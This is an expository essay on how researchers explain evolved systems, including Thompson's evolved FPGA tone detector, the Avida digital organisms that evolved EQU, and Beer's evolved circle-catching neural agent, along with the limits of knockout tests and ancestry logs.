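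The circuit did not improve steadily. By generation 1,100, the best candidate held its output almost perfectly at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone. Three hundred generations later, the best candidate no longer did this and instead responded roughly to both tones. At some point between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the output reversed, so that the 10 kHz tone produced the high voltage. The score does not depend on which tone produces the high voltage, so the reversal may have arisen by drift or been carried along with another change that raised the score.

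Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The chip's makers intended each cell to output a 0 or a 1, but the transistors in a cell pass through every voltage in between. The score rewarded any behavior that separated the tones, so the search produced an analog circuit from these digital parts.

Thompson had all 1,800 bits of the finished design, as well as data saved throughout the run, but he told New Scientist, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works" (Davidson, 1997, *Creatures from primordial silicon*). He guessed that loops in the circuit made delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original.

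### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson began his analysis by pruning the circuit diagram. He traced every route a signal could take through the cells to the output, and removed the cells and wires that weren't on any of them. About half remained. Nobody knew how these cells would behave in loops without a clock, so he took the precaution, later justified, of treating all of a cell's inputs as relevant, even those that the cell's logical rule ignores.

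Thompson then used knockouts to find which cells the circuit could do without. A program picked a cell at random and clamped it, fixing its output at 0 or 1. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another, gradually building up the largest set of cells that the circuit didn't need. The procedure went wrong in the top-left corner, where clamping any one of several cells lowered the score too little for the test to detect, but clamping all of them did noticeable damage. Thompson had to settle these cases by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Any knockout test that relies on a noisy score can miss small effects in the same way.

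Thompson's diagram shades some of the thirty-two remaining cells gray. No chain of connections leads from a gray cell's own output to the circuit's output, and pruning had already removed these cells from the diagram. Yet clamping them made the circuit work less well. Clamping one in the top-left corner caused only a few stray pulses or a short delay before the output switched. Clamping one at the bottom right severely impaired the circuit. Two connections that the circuit used did pass through that cell, but Thompson left them intact and clamped only the cell's own output, which had no path to the circuit's output.

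He concluded that the gray cells must influence their neighbors by some route other than the wires between cells. He suggested the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not choose between them.

Popular retellings have been less accurate. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives the number of working cells as 37. It also says that disabling any one of five disconnected cells stopped the circuit from telling the tones apart, and that these cells most likely acted through magnetic fields. The number 37 probably comes from Davidson, who counted 32 essential cells and "a further five". Thompson's paper gives a total of 32, and Taubes includes the disconnected cells in that total. The claim about disabling any one of the disconnected cells is wrong, since clamping a gray cell in the top-left corner did little harm.

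Magnetism was only one of the proposed explanations for the gray cells. Taubes calls electromagnetic coupling the most likely explanation but also mentions the power wiring and the silicon underneath the circuit. Davidson suggests capacitance or induction. Both wrote before Thompson and Layzell's joint analysis, but by 2007 that better account had been in print for eight years.

In a different experiment, one of Layzell's circuits did work by picking up radio waves. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the circuit was supposed to reach a certain frequency by itself, but instead it picked up the hum of a nearby computer and passed it to the oscilloscope.

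Writers also admire how few cells the tone circuit needs, and Taubes reports that Thompson himself called it "flabbergastingly efficient". But the score never rewarded using fewer cells. Thompson suggests, only as a possibility, that the circuit is small because genetic algorithms like his can favor candidates that most mutations leave unharmed. A circuit that depends on few cells has fewer places where a mutation can do damage, so its offspring would be more likely to keep its score, even though its small size did not raise that score.

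### The same bits on different silicon

The string and the list of positions were enough to establish what the greenhouse vent controller does, but they are not enough for Thompson's circuit because the same 1,800 bits behave differently on different pieces of silicon.

Thompson loaded the final population into another 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best candidate lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, the search had restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its best candidate also got worse, but a different one worked perfectly.

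The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During the run, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 31.2 °C, its output was steadily high for tones above 4.5 kHz, steadily low for tones below 1.6 kHz, and switched rapidly in between. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Each change shifted the boundary between high and low tones enough that the output flickered a small fraction of the time on one of the two test tones. Thompson and Layzell also found that the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model, but Taubes exaggerates in writing that Thompson's circuits wouldn't work on another chip or if the temperature changed by a few degrees.

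Even a perfect log of this run would omit part of the design. The bits determine how the cells connect, but the circuit also depends on tiny differences in speed and capacitance that nobody chose or measured.

For a long time other researchers could not easily repeat this kind of work, because Xilinx had discontinued the chip and later chips had secret configuration formats. The experiments became possible again after outsiders worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used it to test how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, a ring of cells around which a signal travels repeatedly, and loaded the same bits onto four chips under the same room conditions. The rings ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%.

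A designer can make a circuit tolerate a 6% difference, but an evolved circuit may have no such tolerance. Whitley and colleagues evolved another oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others. Two produced no output, and the third produced a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The result comes from a single circuit that was unstable even on its own chip, so it can't show how often evolved circuits fail to transfer. It does show that dependence on one particular device isn't limited to hardware from the 1990s.

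Thompson proposed to deal with the problem by having the search score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. Taubes later found him doing this with five chips, a few of them the equivalent of factory seconds.

### A circuit that measures time while standing still

In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published a second analysis of the original circuit. They first analyzed it as if it were digital, drawing a diagram with each cell as an ordinary logic gate and dividing it into three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contained loops that break the usual rules of digital design, so they knew it could not fully explain the circuit.

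When the input is high, parts A and B stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of its other input, and many gates in the circuit can settle in this way. A high input makes them settle one after another until every loop in A and B is broken. Both parts then stay still until the input goes low. Meanwhile, part C, which is a loop, holds the output at its current value.

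The test tones were square waves, in which high pulses alternate with gaps of the same length. A pulse lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Thompson and Layzell noticed that the output changed only at the end of a pulse, so they fed in single pulses, which the search had never done. The output went high after one short pulse and low after one long pulse. The length of the gaps made no difference.

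The tone detector therefore responds to the length of the last high pulse, not to the tone itself. Pulse length and frequency always went together in the test tones, like the postcode and the missed payments in the bank's records, so separating them required an input from outside the tests.

This let them explain why the circuit gave any particular output, but made it harder to explain how it did so. The correct output appears within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. Something must have changed during the pulse to mark how much time had passed, yet according to the diagram nothing had changed since the first 20 nanoseconds.

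Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways:

- **Power.** A chip of this type draws power mainly when its voltages are changing. During the pulse, consumption fell to its idle level.
- **Internal signals.** They routed signals from inside the circuit to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed the circuit's behavior or stopped it working. But they managed to watch at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and saw no activity during the pulse.
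- **Glitches.** Pulses too brief to show up at the pin might still have been circulating. So they used two cells to build a "glitch catcher", a detector that would switch if such a pulse went by. It caught nothing.
- **Simulation.** They simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit never managed the task, but it too settled within a few tens of nanoseconds.
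- **Rebuilding.** They built the circuit again from separate small chips, with similar relative delays. This version failed as well, and it also showed no activity during a pulse.

Together, these checks rule out Thompson's earlier guess about delayed copies of the signal, because nothing was circulating that could be a copy. Neither a simulation nor a rebuilt circuit can do the task, so whatever keeps the time is probably a property of the original chip that does not appear in the logic diagram.

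### An ancestor that almost worked

The best clue came from the history of the run. A mechanism may be easier to see when it first appears, because later refinements that bring the behavior closer to what the score rewards can obscure it. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit in the run that responded to the input frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency.

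The two circuits have identical logic diagrams. Some of the mutations between them, for example, only changed which neighbor supplies an input that a cell's logical rule ignores. On the real chip, these mutations determined whether the circuit responded to the length of a pulse, but anyone reading the log would have classed them as neutral and their survival as drift. A complete record of the lineage could have led an investigator to the right generation and the right bits, but only running both circuits on that chip would show that the bits mattered.

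Thompson and Layzell could recognize the oscillations in part A of the finished circuit because they had seen similar ones in its ancestor. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, and the way it starts depends on how long the pulse was. Parts B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this stage in simulation.

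That also explained the gray cells. Signals from part A have to reach parts B and C with exact timing, and every gray cell lies on or beside their path. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the gray cells on the chip. So the gray cells fine-tune the delays on nearby connections, and this explanation doesn't require them to broadcast a signal of their own.

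The search may have kept the gray cells because they removed stray spikes from the output. Clamping some of these cells causes stray pulses, and the last stray spikes disappeared between generations 3,500 and 4,100. But testing this explanation would require reverting the mutations that gave the gray cells their settings and scoring the resulting circuits on the same corner of the same chip.

Thompson and Layzell could not find out what determines how part A starts. They ruled out circulating signals, heat from the circuit itself, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

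Repeating Thompson's experiment would not necessarily reveal how his circuit kept time. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new tone discriminator, evolved on an iCE40 with a method that can reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as earlier approaches. This shows that Thompson's success was not a fluke of one chip, but a new run on a different chip may have found another way to keep time.

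### Understanding without separate parts

Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may have no parts with separate functions, so engineers may not be able to explain it in the usual way, by saying what each part does. Thompson had already given a reason to expect this. Human designers break a circuit into parts and restrict how those parts affect each other, because otherwise they couldn't work out on paper what the circuit would do. A search that tests candidates on real hardware doesn't need these restrictions. So conventional circuits are readable partly because people couldn't have designed them otherwise.

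The warning is reasonable, but the tone circuit is not a very good example of it, because Thompson and Layzell's explanation gives different jobs to part A, parts B and C, and the gray cells. They got stuck on the physics of one step, and a neater division into parts might not have helped. Small evolved neural networks, which researchers often analyze as dynamical systems, are a better test of whether one can explain a system without assigning jobs to its parts.

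Thompson and Layzell also argued that an analyst can answer useful questions about a circuit without fully understanding it, and their evidence for this is stronger. Their main example was long-term reliability. Some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behavior, which a search that tests each candidate for five seconds cannot detect. Davidson quotes Inman Harvey, a colleague of Thompson's, asking who would guarantee a safety-critical component that nobody understands. Harvey and the Swiss chip researcher Pierre Marchal agreed that exhaustive testing would have to assure the safety of such chips, and that their inner workings would then not matter. However, a test cannot rule out a failure that takes longer to develop than the test lasts.

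Thompson and Layzell used what they knew about the circuit's internals to conclude that a slow internal drift toward failure was highly unlikely. Every high pulse forces the circuit's logic back into a fixed, stable state, and this happens about a thousand times a second even with the slower tone.

This argument has a gap because the circuit stores the length of a pulse in something other than its logic state. Resetting the logic might not clear that store, so one pulse could affect how the circuit responds to the next. The single-pulse tests reduce this concern, since the circuit classified a pulse correctly with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side. An engineer would still have to test the effects of heat and aging separately.

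## Digital organisms with a complete family tree

No log of Thompson's run could have been complete, because the tone detector depended partly on the physical properties of the silicon. Experiments in Avida, a software platform in which short computer programs evolve on simulated processors, don't have this problem, because a list of a program's instructions describes it fully. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how a complex ability arises from simpler ones, a question that is hard to answer from fossils. They had every ancestor of the final program on file and could go back and change any of them.

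### Programs that earn their running time

Researchers call Avida's programs digital organisms because they copy themselves. Avida introduces random errors into the copying. Each instruction has a 0.25% chance of turning into another of the 26 available kinds, and each copy has a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The experiment began with 3,600 identical organisms, which filled all the space, so every new organism replaced an existing one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing.

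In Avida, an organism's fitness is its expected rate of reproduction. The program doesn't rank the organisms and pick parents, as the earlier genetic algorithms did. An organism can reproduce faster by copying itself more efficiently or by getting more of the energy it needs to run its instructions. It gets extra energy by reading in 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logic function. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions, which work on strings A and B one position at a time.

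| Function | Outputs 1 where | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs AND and EQU gets 128 times the energy of an equally long one that performs no functions. An organism is rewarded only once in its lifetime for each function.

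EQU, short for "equals", is the hardest of the nine. Given 1100 and 1010, it outputs 1001, because the strings agree in the first and last positions. An organism has to get all 32 positions right to earn anything. NAND is the only logic operation among the 26 instructions, so an organism has to build every other function from one or more NANDs and the right instructions for reading, moving and writing strings. The reward for a function is 2 to the power of the smallest number of NANDs it requires, which is five for EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions and couldn't copy itself.

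No single mutation gives the ancestor even the simplest of the nine functions. Yet in the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the most common organism at the end of the run performed all nine.

### The step that halved fitness

The lineage of that organism has 344 steps, or births at which the offspring differed genetically from its parent, with many thousands of exact copies in between. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful.

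Fifteen of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, and they may have hitchhiked with helpful mutations that arose soon afterwards. Two others cut fitness by more than half. One of these damaged the copying routine, and the next step repaired it by changing an instruction in a distant part of the program. The other, step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and one more mutation, at step 111, produced EQU.

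The log is consistent with two explanations of step 110. The EQU mutation might have worked just as well without it, in which case step 110 was a hitchhiker that persisted through extreme luck. Or the EQU mutation might have worked only because step 110 came first. Either way, the log would show the same sequence of genomes and the same fall and rise in fitness.

An organism with the second mutation but not the first would distinguish them, but the lineage never included one. Lenski and colleagues made one by taking the first organism that could perform EQU and reverting the mutation from step 110.

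| | Without the step 111 mutation | With the step 111 mutation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the step 110 mutation** | no EQU (step 109) | no EQU (made by reversion) |
| **With the step 110 mutation** | no EQU (step 110) | EQU (step 111) |

The organism lost EQU, so step 110 was necessary for it. The log contains three of the four combinations, but answering the question required the fourth. The bank's records had the same kind of gap, since they included no borrowers from Riverside who had paid on time.

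The step 110 mutation therefore had no selective reason behind it when it first appeared. It was only harmful, and its carriers survived by luck. One step later, it helped earn a 32-fold reward, and selection preserved it for that reason. Anyone who sorted the steps by their immediate effects would classify this one as harmful and might never examine it again.

To check how common this was, the researchers ran 50 populations under identical conditions, and 23 of them evolved EQU. In each of the 23, they looked at the step just before EQU appeared. Five of those steps were harmful, including the one above. Reverting them removed EQU in three cases and left it intact in two. So a harmful step right before EQU was necessary about half the time, though five cases give only a very rough proportion. A step's position in the log was not enough to tell whether EQU depended on it. Lenski and colleagues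 tested only the last step before EQU, so we can't tell from this experiment how many earlier harmful steps were necessary.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, found the harmful steps less surprising than Lenski and colleagues did. Chance alone should carry some harmful mutations along in a population of only 3,600. They also estimated how often a harmful mutation and a second one that redeems it should succeed together. If the first arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction *s*, it lasts for about 1/*s* generations. The second, arising at rate μ₂, has to turn up in that time. Successful pairs therefore accumulate at a rate of roughly

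μ₁μ₂ / s

compared with μ₁ for a mutation that helps by itself. For a first mutation that halves fitness, and a second that must put one particular instruction in one particular place, Avida's error rate makes the pair about 5,000 times rarer than a single helpful mutation. Barton and Zuidema suggest that populations may use up the single improvements and then have to wait for pairs. In most living things mutation rates are so low that the wait would be far too long. How often a search depends on harmful steps is therefore partly a matter of its settings, and the three cases in 23 are no guide to other systems.

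A later experiment tested the importance of harmful mutations more directly, by forbidding them. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) reports that digital organisms evolving under this ban ended up less fit than unrestricted ones. Art Covert, who worked on the study, wrote afterwards that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to help. If he is right, nobody could fix the log by having the program flag important mutations as they occur.

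### Why knockouts undercount

Lenski and colleagues used knockouts to find which instructions the first organism to perform EQU needed for that function. They replaced each of its 60 instructions, one at a time, with one that does nothing. In 35 cases, the organism could no longer perform EQU.

Of the 35 instructions necessary for EQU, eight came from the original ancestor and 27 evolved. All but one of those 27 appeared in the lineage before any organism in it could perform EQU, so the reward for EQU can't be what first favored them. Simpler functions are the likely explanation for many, since 22 of the 35 were also necessary for at least one simpler function. Once EQU existed, losing any of the 35 meant losing the largest reward, and selection removed the organisms that did. A knockout on the finished program can therefore reveal only why an instruction stayed, which may differ from why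 it first spread.

The researchers ran the same test on the first EQU performer in each of the 23 successful populations. The number of necessary instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The 17 is only a lower limit, because Lenski and colleagues found some redundancy in that organism when they looked more closely. It therefore doesn't show that evolution beat the best handwritten program, which used 19 instructions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, nevertheless states that the evolved solutions used "anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions".

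Suppose a program needs instruction C and also needs either A or B, which do the same job. Knock out A, and B does the job. Knock out B, and A does it. Only the loss of C causes a failure, so single knockouts give a count of one, although no working version has fewer than two of these instructions. The organism with 17 may well have used more than the handwritten program did. (Nobody has proved that 19 is the minimum, so it is also possible that it used fewer.)

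Knocking out instructions two at a time catches this. A program of 60 instructions has 1,770 pairs, which is manageable. *Information content of colored motifs in complex networks* (2011) describes such a test on genomes from a digital organism's line of descent. It compares the damage from each double knockout with the damage expected if the effects of the two single knockouts multiplied, and links the two instructions if these differ by more than a factor of about seven. The last genome in the line had 610 linked pairs. But if three instructions can stand in for one another, even double knockouts won't reveal them, and 60 instructions have 34,220 triples to test.

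Moreno (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity*, proposes a method that takes less computation. It removes instructions from a genome at random until it can't remove another without a detectable loss, which leaves a "skeleton". In the example above, every skeleton contains C and just one of A and B, so removing A from a skeleton that lacks B does detectable damage. Instructions that are often missing from skeletons, but cause serious damage when removed from the skeletons they are in, are probably redundant. Moreno tried this on an artificial genome with known effects, and 20 skeletons were enough to identify 80 of its 94 redundant sites.

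Single knockouts also miss parts whose effects are too small to measure one by one, as Thompson found in one corner of his circuit. To estimate how many there are, Moreno knocks out larger and larger random sets of sites and measures how quickly damage becomes likely. On a test genome with 50 such sites, the estimate was 30. These are early trials on genomes that Moreno designed, and they leave out the random noise in fitness measurements that makes small effects hard to detect.

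If knocking out a part breaks something, an auditor has good evidence that the part was in use, but a harmless knockout is weak evidence that it wasn't.

### Running evolution again

The reversion at step 110 explains how one population came to perform EQU. Comparing that population with the other 49 helps show which parts of its history were unique.

Most of the details varied between populations. EQU first appeared anywhere between step 51 and step 721, though in principle 16 mutations to the ancestor would have been enough. The mutation that finally produced EQU was sometimes a replaced instruction, sometimes an insertion, and in some populations a deletion. The parents of the first EQU performers could already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, but each simpler function was missing from at least one of those parents. In 18 of the 23 successful populations, the step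 before EQU did no harm, but someone who had only the first lineage might have concluded that organisms get to EQU by sacrificing NAND.

The replicates also provide evidence about why organisms were selected. Twenty of the 23 mutations that produced EQU did enough damage elsewhere, usually by destroying a simpler function, that they would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. In these cases, we can safely say there was selection *for* EQU and not merely selection *of* organisms that happened to have it. The other three mutations would have been beneficial even without that reward, so EQU was not their only advantage.

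Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, running ten populations under each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). It had evolved in 46% of populations when every function was rewarded, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, they ran 50 populations in which only EQU was rewarded. None evolved it, even though these populations produced about 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded.

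| Functions with a reward | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

So EQU depended on rewards for simpler functions, but not on any particular one or two of them. Even a complete log of a single run could not have established this, because the rewards never changed during a run, which left no before and after to compare.

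Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler, rewarded ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate stages, and that the runs rewarding only EQU confirmed it. That is a fair defense of the theory, but the 46% success rate is specific to this list of rewards and is weak evidence of how easily complex abilities evolve in general.

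Replicate runs show what tends to produce EQU, but not why this organism uses these 35 instructions. The bank would face the same limit if it repeated its loan search 100 times. Researchers can get closer to an explanation with a replay experiment, in which they restart evolution many times from each of several successive points in one history and record how often the ability evolves again. A sudden rise in that frequency marks the point at which the outcome became likely. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, used replays to find single mutations that sharply raised the chance that organisms would later evolve a simple form of learning. These mutations showed no obvious sign of their importance when they first arose.

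*Summarizing Populations* (Escondo and Ferguson, 2026) compared ways of choosing the starting organisms for a replay, using more than 176 million replays of a simple search on 20-bit strings. The most accurate method restarts from a copy of the entire population as it was. Many studies of digital organisms have instead filled the starting population with copies of one ancestor from the winning lineage, which consistently overestimates the chance of success. For example, only two organisms ever had the genome at step 110, and both were reproducing at less than half their parent's rate. Starting a replay with 3,600 copies of it would make EQU look far more likely than it was. Starting from the most common genome at the time underestimates the chance of success, because it leaves out rare but promising organisms.

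### What pruning deletes

Replaying from whole populations requires a record of them, which most researchers don't keep. In *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) estimate that Avida produces about 200 million births a day on a single processor. Recording every birth would soon fill a disk.

The usual remedy is pruning, which is the default in Phylotrack, the ancestry-tracking library from Dolson and colleagues. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson, 2024) describes the procedure. For each organism, the tracker counts the offspring whose lines are still alive. When an organism dies with a count of zero, the tracker deletes its entry and subtracts one from its parent's count. If the parent is also dead and its count is now zero, the tracker deletes the parent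 too, and continues up the tree until it reaches an ancestor that is alive or has living descendants. The record then grows roughly with the size of the living population instead of the total number of births.

Moreno and colleagues note that pruning introduces no uncertainty into later analysis, which is true of the survivors' ancestry. The reversion and knockout tests on the EQU lineage would have worked equally well with a pruned record, provided that it stored each ancestor's genome. But many questions about reasons concern why one candidate survived rather than another, and answering them requires a record of the candidate that didn't survive, which pruning removes.

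In the greenhouse vent example, pruning after the third generation would delete 1a, 1d, 2b and 2d, which have no descendants among the survivors. Candidate 2d had tied with 2c for second place and lost the coin toss, so without its entry, 2c would appear to have become a parent on merit. Pruning would also remove the bank's losing candidate, the only evidence that the search had found a rule based on missed payments that scored as well as the postcode rule.

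Pruning also distorts how common each kind of mutation appears to be. About 41% of the steps leading to EQU were beneficial, although beneficial mutations are rare in Avida. The lineage contains so many because it outcompeted the others. To learn how often a mutation that halves fitness leads to a useful function, a researcher would also have to count the ones that didn't.

Phylotrack's users can switch pruning off if they have enough storage. If a simulation is exactly repeatable, they may also be able to recover the pruned lineages by rerunning it from its random seed, but neither option is possible in the largest recent experiments.

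### Ancestry by sampling

These experiments run on the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a chip with more than 850,000 small processors. Each processor hosts its own population and sends migrants to its neighbors. *Trust, but Verify* describes runs with 226 million organisms and 5 million generations, or more than a quadrillion births. At 16 bytes per birth, a bare list of parents would take up about 18 million gigabytes, but the chip has only 44 gigabytes of memory. The processors exchange migrants without waiting for one another, so rerunning from the same seed would not exactly reproduce the first run.

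The researchers therefore estimate ancestry afterwards, much as biologists do from DNA. Every newborn inherits its parent's list of markers and adds a random one. Two organisms have the same markers up to the point where their lines separated. If the markers for generations 100, 200, 300 and 400 are 1011 in one organism and 1001 in the other, their lines had separated by generation 300.

To save space, each marker is a single bit and each organism has room for only 64, so new markers overwrite old ones. The method used in these runs keeps fewer markers from the distant past than from the recent past. Single bits also match by chance half the time, which makes organisms look more closely related than they are. On average, two lines appear to split one marker later than they did, and where the surviving markers are far apart, that error can span many generations. Researchers can correct for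 the average error but not for the error in any particular case.

Building the tree used to be the bottleneck. The program has to match each organism's markers against the tree so far, and it may need to search many branches when a marker is missing. In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis*, Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a way to skip markers that no later organism will have. They built trees of a billion genomes, from simulations with 954 trillion births, in under three hours each.

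Such trees can reveal causes that nobody was looking for. In one set of runs, related lineages kept drifting from the bottom of the chip to the top, when they should have moved at random. The researchers traced this to a slight bias in migration between processors, a fault in the simulation that fitness scores alone would probably not have exposed.

If the researchers save sampled genomes throughout a run, the tree can include lines that later died out. But they kept only about one organism in a million, so the chance of catching either of the two organisms with the step 110 genome would be about two in a million. This problem hasn't come up so far, because the organisms in these tree-building experiments are little more than a fitness value and a set of markers, with no parts to explain. In a run of that size with organisms like Avida's, an investigator might have one genome from before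 EQU and one from after it, with perhaps ten mutations between them. The investigator could still use reversion to identify the mutations that EQU needed. But to find out that one of them had first cut fitness by half, the investigator would have to work out the order in which the ten arose, from more than 3.6 million possible orders.

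## Small evolved neural networks that steer simulated animals

Researchers can see exactly when an Avida organism first earns a reward, because it either outputs the right 32 bits or it doesn't. An animal's behavior is harder to score. Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to design neural networks, often ones that steer simulated animals or robots. The network receives readings from the animal's sensors and controls its motors. The candidate is the network's list of connection weights and, in some methods, also its wiring (which neurons it has and which of them connect). The program runs each animal through a life in a simulated world, and fitness measures how well that whole life went.

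Many of the networks that researchers have analyzed closely have only 10 to 50 neurons. Researchers can record every neuron at every moment and disable any of them, which biologists can rarely do with a living brain.

### One score for a whole life

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, evolved foragers that lived on a walled grid. Poison lay scattered over the whole grid, but food only in one corner. A forager could sense the cell it stood on and the three cells ahead, and it couldn't tell food from poison until it was standing on it. It lived for 150 steps, and at each step it could move forward, turn or try to eat. The program then computed

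fitness = (food eaten − poison eaten) / food available

Suppose a forager turns left at step 30 and so reaches the food. It eats 12 of the 20 food items and two pieces of poison, so it scores (12 − 2)/20 = 0.5. That score doesn't show how much the left turn or the poison contributed to it. Selection also can't keep the turn and discard the mistakes, because the same weights produced both.

A log of all 150 steps would show that the turn came before the meals, but not whether the meals depended on it. A right turn might have led to food just as quickly. An investigator could find out by restarting the animal's life at step 30 with a right turn instead.

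Luck also affects the score, because the food and poison lie in different places in each life. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues averaged scores over 5,000 lives when they wanted an accurate measurement, but the search scored each forager on only one. A forager could become a parent because its food happened to be easy to reach.

For comparison, they trained other foragers with SARSA, a reinforcement learning method that revises its estimate of an action's value after each step. SARSA does assign credit within a life, although its estimates can be wrong. Some of the evolved foragers scored far higher than the SARSA ones, but this was because they had evolved a memory, which the SARSA foragers lacked.

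### An agent that catches circles

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) studied a single evolved network in great detail. The network moves a disc left and right as objects fall toward it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven rays measure the distance to the object, and each ray feeds one sensory neuron. Five interneurons connect the sensory neurons to two motor neurons.

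The search scored each candidate on 24 falls. The score depended only on the horizontal distance between the agent and the object when the object reached the agent's level, not on how the agent had moved before then. Candidates scored well by ending up close to circles and far from diamonds.

After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on those 24 falls and 97.08% on 10,000 falls from random starting positions. It did badly when circles started in certain gaps between the positions used in the search.

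Beer first looked for the reason behind the agent's decision. The circle is 30 units wide and fits exactly inside the diamond, which is 42.4 units wide. The two shapes therefore differ only in the diamond's four corners, and the agent can see just three of these. Beer made objects with every combination of the three. A single corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid an object, but the corner pointing down at the agent made very little difference.

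This suggested that the agent responds to width. Beer tested the idea with lines, wedges, ellipses and other shapes, and found that the agent switched from catching objects to avoiding them at an average width of 33.1 units.

The agent started catching objects again at a width of around 40 units. The rule that it avoids everything wider than the earlier cutoff is therefore false, even though it fits nearly all the circles and diamonds. The search had never presented objects around 40 units wide, so catching them had never affected a score.

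Width and the downward corner always went together in the tests, like the postcode and the missed payments in the bank's records, so the score can't show why the agent relies on width. Beer ran 14 versions of the experiment, and seven produced agents that scored above 90%. Other agents might use other features, but Beer analyzed only the best one in depth.

Beer also swapped circles for diamonds, and the reverse, partway through a fall to find out when the agent decides. The agent alternated between being committed and being open to change until very late in the fall, so the recording contains no single moment of decision. If there had been one, swaps after it would have had no effect.

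### Agent and object as one system

To answer the how-question, Beer treated the network, the agent's body and the falling object as a single dynamical system, a set of quantities with rules for how each changes over time. Each neuron follows an equation of the form

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the neuron's internal state and τᵢ sets how slowly it changes. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ sets how easily neuron j becomes active, and σ turns its state into an output between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is the input from a ray, which only sensory neurons receive. (The full version also has an adjustable gain for the sensory neurons.)

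Two more equations describe the object's position relative to the agent. The object falls at a constant speed, and its relative horizontal position changes with the difference between the two motor outputs. All 16 equations together form a loop, because the agent's movements change what its rays detect, which changes its next movements.

Beer plotted all 24 falls together. The paths formed two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for those that started on the right. The agent overshoots when centering itself under an object, so the bundles swing back and forth across the midline. With circles, they cross three times, then meet at the midline the fourth time and stay there, so the agent catches the circle. With wider objects, the swings come earlier and the bundles no longer meet at that point. At a width of about 40, they meet at the third crossing instead, which explains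 the unexpected catches.

If this is right, the agent should meet still wider objects at the second crossing, and then, as width increases further, at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both. The agent caught some diamonds between about 48 and 55 units wide, and from about 59 units upward it caught more as width increased.

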